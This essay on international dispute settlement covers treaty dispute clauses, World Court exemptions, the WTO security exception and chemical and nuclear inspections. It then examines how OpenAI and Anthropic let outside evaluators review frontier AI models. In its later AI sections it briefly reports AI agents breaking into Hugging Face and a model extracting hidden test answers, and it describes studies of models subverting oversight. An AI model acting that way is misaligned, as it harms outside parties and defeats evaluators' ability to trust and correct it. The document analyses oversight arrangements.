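Research on international cooperation used to consist mostly of case studies picked to illustrate their authors' theories. Koremenos (2009) built a random sample as an alternative, which she describes in *The Continent of International Law*. She listed the agreements in the United Nations treaty collection under economics, the environment, human rights and security (which includes disarmament), put them in random order and checked each against her criteria. She dropped agreements with only one state as a party, agreements that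 merely carried out an earlier treaty, and agreements too vague for anyone to observe compliance. The sample at that stage went up to 1986 and had about 140 agreements, 25 of them on security.

Trained coders then answered more than 500 questions about the text of each agreement. At least two coders worked independently on each agreement, and on average they disagreed on about 4% of the quantitative questions. Koremenos and a separate group judged what problem the states were trying to solve. They looked only at the agreement's substantive goals, so that the presence of a dispute clause would not influence their judgement.

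Koremenos (2007) reports in *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions* that about half of the international agreements studied have some provision for disputes, counting everything from a promise of friendly negotiations to compulsory adjudication. Guzman's figure was one in five, but he counted only clauses that require the parties to use a disinterested third party.

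Dispute clauses don't seem to follow the pattern expected on the sovereignty-cost view. *(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos, 2016) reports that less than a third of environmental agreements have one, compared with about twice as large a share of human rights agreements. On that view, human rights agreements should have the smaller share, because they concern how a government treats its own citizens, while environmental agreements are often fairly technical.

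Büthe (2008) argues that states should be particularly hesitant to delegate the setting of food-safety standards, because these are often the technical basis for politically sensitive rules about health. Governments nevertheless gave such standards legal weight when they created the WTO, whose food-safety agreement refers to standards from outside expert bodies.

The sample is too small for a precise comparison between security and economic agreements. If about half of the 25 security agreements had a dispute clause, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 30% to 70%, so a sizeable difference between the two subjects could be due to chance.

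### Do states add a clause when they need one?

Koremenos's rival explanation is that states include dispute provisions when the problem they are trying to solve calls for them. She expects more provisions where each party is tempted to cheat, where uncertainty is high, or where a government needs to bind itself against a later change of policy. If states only have to coordinate, for instance by picking one of two technical standards, nobody gains by cheating afterwards and a tribunal would have little to do.

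France and Mauritius faced all of these problems in their 1973 investment treaty. Each state might gain by seizing the other's investments, but both would lose if both did so. Mauritius depended on sugar and had a fast-growing population, so neither government could predict how its economy would develop. Mauritius also wanted to assure foreign investors that a future government would not take their property. On Koremenos's account, both governments had good reasons to want a tribunal, however much they valued their sovereignty.

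The coders found these problems at different rates in the four subjects:

| Problem (% of agreements) | Economics | Environment | Human rights | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation to cheat | 29 | 20 | 30 | 24 |
| Uncertainty about what others are doing | 1 | 28 | 52 | 8 |
| Uncertainty about future conditions | 80 | 48 | 43 | 68 |
| Need to tie one's own hands | 32 | 4 | 13 | 0 |

Her theory fits human rights and environmental agreements better than the sovereignty-cost view does. Human rights agreements more often involve a temptation to cheat, and far more often doubt about what other governments are doing, so states have more use for a dispute clause. But none of the security agreements involved a government's need to limit its own future choices, which was common in economic agreements. Her theory would therefore also predict somewhat fewer dispute clauses in security agreements.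 Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing security and economic agreements that address the same problem.

Both explanations could be partly right. Koremenos and Betz, in *The design of dispute settlement procedures in international agreements*, note that people who focus on sovereignty costs are puzzled that states ever delegate, while those who think law works better when it is more lawlike are puzzled that so many agreements have no dispute settlement procedure. Guzman's condition allows both need and cost to matter, since a strong temptation to cheat makes a tribunal valuable only if a ruling could change what states do.

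Other results from the same data count against explaining delegation by power alone. *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* (Koremenos 2008) finds that almost half of the agreements delegate something, most commonly dispute resolution. States delegate to outside bodies more often when the parties are numerous or dissimilar. Whether a superpower had signed made no difference to delegation.

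Koremenos also tested whether states delegate disputes more often when the agreement is incomplete. She scored each agreement's completeness from its length, its precision, its annexes, its references to other treaties and how simple its problem was. Adding these up gave a correlation between completeness and arbitration or adjudication of −0.027, which is practically zero. Factor analysis, which weights the components by how much they vary together, gave −0.451. She considers the second measure better, but the result needs confirmation because it depends on how the index is built. If it holds, states often accept arbitration or adjudication because they couldn't settle every question in the agreement.

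### Keeping the armed forces out of court

States' decisions about which disputes to exempt are better evidence about security disputes than the treaty counts. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented. They may consent to a single case or join a treaty that sends disputes about its terms to the Court. A state may also make a standing declaration that allows any other state with such a declaration to sue it. This is called the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, though making the declaration is voluntary.

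About 75 of the UN's 193 members have a declaration in force accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Among the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom does. France had one when Australia and New Zealand sued it in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. France refused to appear in court and withdrew its declaration in January 1974.

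Many declarations have exceptions, several of which concern war or weapons. India excludes disputes connected with hostilities, armed conflict and self-defence. Britain added its exception for nuclear weapons after being sued over disarmament. In 2014 the Marshall Islands tried to sue all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to pursue disarmament, but only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted compulsory jurisdiction. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote ended it on the ground that the two countries had no legal dispute when the case began. Four months later, Britain excluded disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also consent and take part.

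Governments have also excluded disputes over matters that are hardly central to national survival. Japan excluded disputes about living resources of the sea in 2015, after losing a case about whaling. Canada had excluded disputes about certain fishing measures in 1994, shortly before its officers seized a Spanish trawler on the high seas. Both governments seem to have been responding to a particular case that they had lost or expected to lose, whatever its subject.

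An exemption is much stronger if the state that uses it also decides whether it applies. When the United States accepted compulsory jurisdiction in 1946, it excluded matters within its domestic jurisdiction "as determined by the United States". Such a clause, which lawyers call self-judging, can backfire because consent at the Court is reciprocal, so the other side can invoke the same exemption. In 1957, Norway defeated a French claim over unpaid bonds by invoking a self-judging exemption in France's own declaration.

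The United States didn't invoke its exception when Nicaragua sued in April 1984. Nicaragua complained that the United States had mined its harbours and was arming the Contras, rebels fighting its government. Three days before the filing, the United States had tried to exclude Central American disputes with immediate effect, although its declaration promised six months' notice of any termination. It also argued that judges could not properly handle a continuing armed conflict. The Court rejected both arguments in November 1984 and accepted the case.

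In January 1985 the United States stopped taking part in the case, and in October it gave notice that it was ending its acceptance of the court's compulsory jurisdiction. It has not accepted that jurisdiction since. The court continued without it and ruled in 1986 that the United States had used force unlawfully, intervened in Nicaragua's affairs and owed reparations. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991, after a change of government, without having received any reparations.

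In October 1984, while the Nicaragua case was pending, five judges of the same Court fixed a sea boundary between the United States and Canada in the Gulf of Maine. The line decided which country controlled valuable fishing grounds, and both governments accepted it. They had jointly chosen to bring that dispute, whereas Nicaragua relied on a consent the United States had given in 1946 to cover disputes it couldn't foresee. The cases therefore differed in the kind of consent as well as the subject. Still, it is hard to imagine the United States volunteering to have its support for the Contras judged.

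The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea subjects most disputes to compulsory, binding procedures, but Article 298 lets a state opt out for certain subjects, including sea boundaries, military activities and matters before the Security Council. The United States has not joined the convention. The other four permanent members of the Security Council have, and all four have opted out for disputes over military activities.

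A tribunal, not the state, decides whether a dispute falls within one of these exemptions. In the Philippines' case against China over the South China Sea, the arbitrators had to decide whether China's construction of artificial islands was military. In 2016, they accepted China's repeated statements that the work was civilian. They declined to rule on a standoff between Chinese government ships and Philippine marines because they considered it military. China had refused to take part in the case, and it rejected the award.

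### Who decides what counts as security?

Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that the WTO inherited, contains an exception with much looser wording. It lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action relates to nuclear materials or arms supplies, or the state takes it in time of war or another emergency in international relations. A separate paragraph lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to those interests, so a tribunal could have to judge a security claim with very little evidence.

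The words "it considers" in Article XXI of the GATT might make the state the only judge of what its security requires. Governments avoided a ruling on this for decades. When Nicaragua challenged an American trade embargo in 1985, the United States agreed to a GATT panel only on condition that it not examine whether Article XXI justified the embargo.

In April 2019, a WTO panel gave the first ruling on whether such panels can review a measure that a state says protects its security. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting goods that crossed Russian territory on their way to Central Asia. Russia replied that the panel had no authority to review a security measure, and the United States, which was not a party, agreed that panels could not review such measures. The panel held that it did have authority and could determine for itself whether a war or emergency existed and whether the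 state had acted during it. The state could decide what its essential security interests were and what it needed to do to protect them, as long as it acted in good faith and the measure had some plausible connection with those interests.

Russia won on that test, because its relations with Ukraine had clearly amounted to an emergency since 2014. Neither side appealed. Russia had lost only the argument about jurisdiction and could keep its restrictions, so its decision not to appeal is weak evidence that a major power had accepted judicial review of its security policy.

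In December 2022, WTO panels applied similar reasoning and ruled against the United States. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye had each challenged the tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium that the United States had imposed in 2018 on national security grounds. The panels held that the tariffs were not a response to a war or a comparably serious emergency. The United States said that the WTO had no right to review its national security judgements, and it appealed the next month.

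Its appeals went to the Appellate Body, which had no members left. Under WTO rules, a panel report takes effect only after any appeal is complete, so a losing state can suspend a ruling indefinitely by filing what trade lawyers call an appeal "into the void". Lester writes in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* that most panel reports have been appealed this way.

When the United States disabled the Appellate Body, its complaints were largely about ordinary trade law, and protecting its armed forces or secrets was not its main reason. American officials said the judges had invented obligations, particularly in cases about duties on cheap imports, had treated their own earlier rulings as precedents, and had missed deadlines. So a state can resist an outside judge just as stubbornly over commercial rules as over its core powers if it thinks the judge has exceeded the mandate.

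The United States also declared that it would preserve American sovereignty when it blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body for the 90th time, in September 2025 (Kanth, 2025, *US blocks Appellate Body appointments, highlighting its sovereignty*). In February 2026 it refused again, while appealing to the empty body against a panel ruling on its Inflation Reduction Act tax credits (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). A request from 130 members to fill the vacancies failed for the 98th time on 23 June 2026 (Kanth, 2026, *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*).

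Some WTO members have built a substitute arrangement, open since 2020, in which arbitrators hear appeals between participants. The United States has not joined. In *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*, Seun thinks that the WTO's ministerial conference in Cameroon in March 2026 treated dispute settlement as a footnote, and that the arrangement's progress is a better guide to the future than the conference.

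The steel case also complicates the idea that resistance grows as disputes move from technical to security matters, because governments can reclassify a dispute. Heath observes in *The New National Security Challenge to the Economic Order* that security policies now cover climate change, pandemics, cybercrime, and threats to infrastructure, industry and the media. If a state can escape review by calling something a security matter, it has a reason to use the label widely. Some of the resistance that seems to result from a dispute's subject may have existed before the state called it a security matter.

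### Inspectors establish facts and governments vote

States often accept outside monitoring even in arms control, one of the most sensitive subjects. Koremenos found that 63% of disarmament agreements formally involve an international organization in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. States cannot safely give up weapons unless they can check that others have done so too. They are more cautious about who may act on what the inspectors find.

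The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Technical Secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit declared sites, take samples and compare what they find with the state's declarations. If there is a problem, the matter goes to an Executive Council of 41 governments and to a conference of all member states. Those governments decide whether to demand a remedy, restrict a member's rights or send a serious case to the United Nations.

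The convention also contains one of the most intrusive procedures states have accepted. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, including a military base, and the accused state may not refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. During the inspection, the host can use "managed access", which means negotiating where inspectors go and taking steps such as covering equipment unrelated to chemical weapons.

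No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The usual explanations concern the risks to the accuser. A government has to accuse another state openly and may have to reveal intelligence to justify the accusation. If the inspectors arrive after the evidence has gone, their report will help clear a guilty state. The accused may also respond by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's own bases. Quiet diplomacy carries much less risk. The threat of a challenge may deter some violations, but nobody can measure that from a procedure that has never been used.

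From 2014, an OPCW mission investigated whether attackers had used chemical weapons in Syria, but it had no mandate to say who they were. The Security Council created a joint investigation by the OPCW and the UN to identify the attackers. It blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. The following year, OPCW member states voted 82 to 24 to let the organization's staff identify perpetrators. The new team concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks in 2017, and in 2021 the member states suspended Syria's voting rights. Outside investigators had gained the power to assign blame despite strong opposition, but governments still voted on the consequences.

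The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divides the work in a similar way. Its inspectors count nuclear material, read instruments and take environmental samples. The Director General reports any problem to the Board of Governors, which consists of 35 states. The Board decides whether a country has failed to comply with its obligations, and it can report the country to the Security Council, where five states have a veto. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. (The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a separate dispute procedure.)

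Under the agency's standard inspection agreement, either side can take a dispute about the agreement's meaning or application to binding arbitration. The arbitrators may not, however, review a finding by the Board that the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons, or any action the Board takes as a result. The question of whether a country might be building a bomb therefore stays with governments.

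North Korea's conduct in 1993 shows how a state can block inspectors when it disagrees with them. Samples suggested that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to see two undisclosed waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had good technical grounds for suspicion but could not force North Korea to open the sites.

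Powerful states can ignore fact-finding too. In March 2003 the agency's head told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

The arrangements described so far divide these powers as follows:

| Body | Who establishes the facts | Who decides | How a state can avoid the decision |
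|---|---|---|---|
| World Court | Judges | Judges | Withhold consent or exclude the subject |
| Law of the sea tribunals | Judges or arbitrators | Judges or arbitrators | Exclude boundaries or military activities in advance |
| WTO | A panel | The panel, subject to appeal | Appeal to a body without members |
| OPCW | Inspectors | Member governments | Win enough votes |
| IAEA | Inspectors | 35 governments, then the Security Council | Win enough votes, rely on a veto, or leave the treaty |

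### Why territory does not fit

Territorial disputes are among the most common cases in international courts, even though few things are more central to a state than its territory and governments have fought over small pieces of it. These cases count against the simplest version of the claim, which implies that states would never let judges give away any of their territory.

After losing at the World Court, several states have given up land that their soldiers occupied. Libya and Chad fought for years over the Aouzou Strip in the Sahara. In February 1994 the Court awarded all of it to Chad, and Libyan troops had left by the end of May. In 2002 the Court ruled that the Bakassi peninsula, which is near offshore oil fields, belonged to Cameroon. Nigeria objected at first but withdrew its troops in 2006.

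Other rulings worked less well. Eritrea and Ethiopia fought a border war that killed tens of thousands of people, and in 2000 they agreed to accept a commission's ruling as final. The commission placed the town of Badme, where the war had started, in Eritrea, and Ethiopia refused for years to hand it over. Thailand obeyed a 1962 judgement that the Preah Vihear temple was in Cambodia, but the two countries fought along that border in 2011 and 2025.

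States choose which disputes go to court, and this explains part of the record. No court has ruled on who owns Kashmir or Taiwan, because the governments concerned would not allow it. Governments that do go to court tend to care less about the disputed land, or to have something to gain from a ruling that they could not get by negotiating. Even when states agree on a sea boundary, most of their treaties leave later disputes to negotiation or don't mention them.

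Selection doesn't explain everything, since Libya had fought a war over the Aouzou Strip and still accepted the result. A ruling on territory also differs from most rulings about weapons or the use of force. Libya knew in advance the most it could lose. The judges worked mainly from old treaties and maps, and did not need to see its military plans. Once Libya had withdrawn its troops, the ruling placed no further limits on how it defended itself. By contrast, the ruling against the Contra policy limited what the United States could do in future conflicts, and a weapons inspector may need access to the programme a state most wants to hide.

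Resistance therefore tends to grow when a dispute touches a state's core powers, though this depends on what counts as a core power. States seem to resist most when a ruling could limit their future means of defence, when they cannot tell how much they might lose, or when the judge needs to see their secrets. National security disputes often have all three features, so the subject is a fair guide to resistance. A border dispute can have none of them, while even a routine trade dispute can leave the losing state unsure how much more it might lose if it believes the judges are making up new rules.

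### Where frontier AI falls

Disputes about the most capable AI models have most of the features that make states resist. A model that can attack a corporate network can also help a government defend its own networks or break into others. An order to withdraw the model would take away a military and intelligence tool as well as a commercial product. Governments would find this harder to accept than losing a known strip of desert, because nobody can say in advance what the model, or the one trained after it, would have been worth.

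Secrecy is a greater obstacle to reviewing AI models than it was for Posner and Yoo's panel on the Rio Grande. Old surveys lose little value when a neutral expert reads them, but much of what a reviewer of an AI model needs to see would be valuable to a rival state. At a chemical plant, managed access would let the host cover unrelated equipment while inspectors still took a sample. With AI, the evidence is often the secret itself. For example, proof that a model can break into a certain kind of network is more or less a set of instructions for doing so.

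Repeated review and the risk of delay give states further reasons to resist. A court can settle a border once, but developers keep changing models and the software around them, so a reviewer would have to return repeatedly, and each review could produce a ruling that the state dislikes. A state that paused after a mistaken ruling might also lose its lead over competitors, and a later correction by the tribunal would not restore it.

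Many AI safety disputes are nevertheless technical. For example, a panel could use transcripts to determine whether GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden answers during METR's test, without deciding whether OpenAI may sell the model or a government may use it. The atomic energy agency's arbitration clause suggests that states might accept a binding answer to such a question if they or their governing board kept control over what followed.

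If a treaty made a restriction follow automatically from a test score, the two would be hard to keep apart. The panel that decided how to count the cheating would also be deciding whether the model stayed in use, and a state that stood to lose from the decision would have a strong reason to call the scoring rule a matter of national security.

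## What have AI developers let outside evaluators decide?

The agreements OpenAI and Anthropic have announced do not oblige either company to follow an evaluator's ruling, so neither has needed a national security exception to avoid one. In the autumn of 2026, both companies let evaluators see more and publish more freely, but kept the decision about release for themselves.

### Who decides under the companies' own policies

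OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its High and Critical thresholds. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the decision.

OpenAI added checks after July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company says it "may" take its determinations to its internal advisory group, which suggests that the group does not always review them. OpenAI also says it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. That was a real restraint, but OpenAI set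 the standards and judged whether the model met them.

The board committee has considerable power on paper. According to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*, in September 2024 it gained the power to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it assured the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release even if the framework allowed it. The chair, Zico Kolter, is a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and the other members named in 2024 were a technology executive, a retired general and a corporate lawyer. They do not run OpenAI, so they are more independent than the advisory group. But they sit on the board of the foundation that controls the company, so they would hardly be a neutral third party in a dispute between OpenAI and somebody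 else.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions left the release decision to the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board before going ahead. In those versions, Anthropic also pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new version drops that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

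The new policy relies heavily on risk reports, in which Anthropic explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. Outside experts review these reports in some circumstances, and their criticism can change what Anthropic writes. METR objected to the February report's section on automated research, then issued an updated review that accounted for revisions it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. But Anthropic also controls the policy's wording, as it showed when it changed the threshold for automated research, so reviewers cannot stop it from changing a threshold they find it has crossed.

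### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match that commitment. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

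Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with several of their competitors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the relevant part as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

A company could keep that pledge, but not Altman's, with a fairly narrow contract. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when OpenAI named its evaluators in November, it said the work supported its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and he suspects the company was retreating from it. He also credits OpenAI with choosing credible partners when nobody was forcing it to.

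Both chief executives mainly promised evaluators access and editorial freedom, but the editorial freedom took some negotiation. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters account based on two people familiar with the talks, reports that both companies still wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies also worried that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

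By 8 October Anthropic's position appeared to have softened. It told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. But it reserved the right to approve reports by firms it had not worked with. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports, and said that it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether the redactions were major.

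The evaluators seem to have had some leverage here because Amodei had written that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A contract giving Anthropic that control would have contradicted him within weeks of his statement. No executive had made a similar public promise about who decides on a release.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had started work inside the company. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

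Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture from the six evaluators. Of these, the architecture details are the most likely to matter for safety. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. The evaluators are bound by their own confidentiality agreements, and METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what they see.

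METR can publish its assessments of risk levels, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. This is a clear improvement for METR, because Anthropic had held a veto over its review of part of the February risk report. Anthropic can still demand redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

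A narrow category can still cover most of the evidence in a particular dispute. Anthropic counts information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and a dispute about how fast AI is speeding up research depends on that information. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment of acceleration show the difficulty, though that assessment was a separate project. METR had about eleven weeks of internal data and interviewed employees, and it concluded that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining the speedup risked giving others a road map for going faster. That is a serious reason to redact, and it would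 apply whatever the evidence showed.

Anthropic decides which of three levels of access an outside evaluator gets. At the lowest level, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is working under those terms on the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving it broader rights afterwards. An evaluator at the middle level gets more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can dispute in public. The highest level, which only METR has, mainly adds employee-like access.

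Anthropic also has a partnership with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, which is to test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic expects them to verify that a company is keeping its safety commitments, and says that it remains responsible for the safety of its own models. To its credit, this rules out using the evaluator as an excuse, but it also leaves the decision with Anthropic.

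Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks because a bank knows its own risks better than outsiders do. Anthropic acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect. One large difference is that METR can write about an unsafe practice it finds at Anthropic but cannot order the company to stop it, as a bank examiner's agency can.

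### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms vary a good deal, so "embedded assessment" at OpenAI means different things in different agreements.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the alignment or control of themselves or their successors (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

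To check these claims, Apollo will get relevant code and data, results from reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and is scored), and the ability to query checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

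Those limits affect some of the four claims more than others. Apollo could refute the first claim with one good example from the code and data of training that rewarded subversion. The claim that models never attempted subversion during internal use is harder to check, because a team that sees selected models over selected periods can support it only for those models and periods.

Under an unusual rule, Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for part of a training run. Apollo could ask for the logs and, if they confirmed this, publish the finding subject to redaction. Without the logs, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's statement. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal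 and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but could not repeat what the engineer had said.

There is a sensible case for requiring attestation, since an engineer may be mistaken and a casual remark is poor evidence. But the requirement also lets OpenAI control the evidence that employees are best placed to supply, which is often about things nobody wrote down.

Transluce, a nonprofit that investigates AI behaviour, will begin a six-week pilot in early December to examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is when a model earns a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. Transluce will get selected tests, a large number of past transcripts and a handful of models with their raw chains of thought, including at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says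 this access is not "employee-like". Transluce can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models.

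Every model is internal-only before it is released, so that last restriction applies while a public warning could still affect the decision to release it.

METR plans two assessments at OpenAI. The first will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR will set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the agreed access. The second will test OpenAI's monitoring systems, though the two organisations had only a preliminary agreement on it when OpenAI announced the plans.

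On 14 October, a month before this announcement, METR had published proposals for how such assessments should work. It wanted developers to let evaluators interview staff privately and publish promptly, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Evaluators studying unreleased models would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's alignment assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

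Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is hard to see how it would settle a dispute between OpenAI and anyone else.

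### The terms side by side

The three agreements with the most detailed public terms compare as follows.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, without customer data, privileged material or, normally, architecture | Code, data, training results and checkpoints for agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
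| Evaluator's staff | Six people, kept separate from other METR projects | Six people | OpenAI approves each person |
| Interviews | Employees may share information as with a colleague | Employees authorized by OpenAI; Apollo may suggest others | Researchers approved by OpenAI |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; employees' statements need attestation or independent evidence | Transluce controls the text, but may not report on internal-only models |
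| Redaction | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| If they disagree | METR can publicly dispute a redaction | Apollo can publicly explain how redactions or a refused attestation limited it | Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and the board committee |
| Decision on release | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |

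These terms don't let an evaluator stop a release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists oversight and dispute resolution among its protocols. Under the agreement with Transluce, a complaint about access, redactions or other conditions goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, and can then go up to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly, and the committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings whatever happens.

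Suppose that in January Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed serious deception in an internal-only model, and that OpenAI's researchers thought Transluce had misread the transcripts. Transluce could ask for more transcripts, and OpenAI could refuse. Transluce could not publish the result, but it could take the full finding to the committee, which can delay the model's release.

An evaluator can therefore reach a committee with the power to stop a release, and OpenAI's management cannot edit what the committee reads. This term comes closest of any in these agreements to outside review with consequences. But the escalation procedure covers the conditions of Transluce's work, and does not oblige the committee to rule on whether Transluce or OpenAI is right about the model. The committee might be fair, but it is part of OpenAI, and Transluce had no part in choosing its members. If it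 sided with OpenAI's researchers, Transluce would have no one else to appeal to.

None of the rights described above gives METR a comparable way to obtain a decision at Anthropic, but METR could publish its conclusion if it concluded that a forthcoming model was too dangerous to release. If Anthropic redacted the evidence, METR could also say that the redactions were unjustified. Customers, investors and governments might then put pressure on Anthropic. That can be a strong incentive, particularly when the company is about to sell shares to the public, as it was in November 2026. This pressure works only if people believe METR, and it is weakest where redactions leave them the least evidence to judge by.

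It is hard to say whether a committee or publication would restrain a developer more. A committee can act before release and with complete evidence, but outsiders may never learn why it did or did not act. Publication brings in people with no ties to the company, but they see less of the evidence and may see it too late.

### Who picks the reviewers, and whom they may talk to

Some of the criticism is about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers, whom they can decline to invite back. A developer could use that power to favour evaluators whose questions it finds comfortable, without suppressing any findings. The two companies do not seem to have done this so far, as both took METR on after it had publicly criticized Anthropic's February report.

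Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are a related worry, and these ties differ. METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them free for research and engineering as well as for the tests. Transluce and its staff are taking no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs. Accenture's evaluators will be paid by the company they evaluate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture also each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation, so Accenture would have a lot to lose if it fell out with Anthropic.

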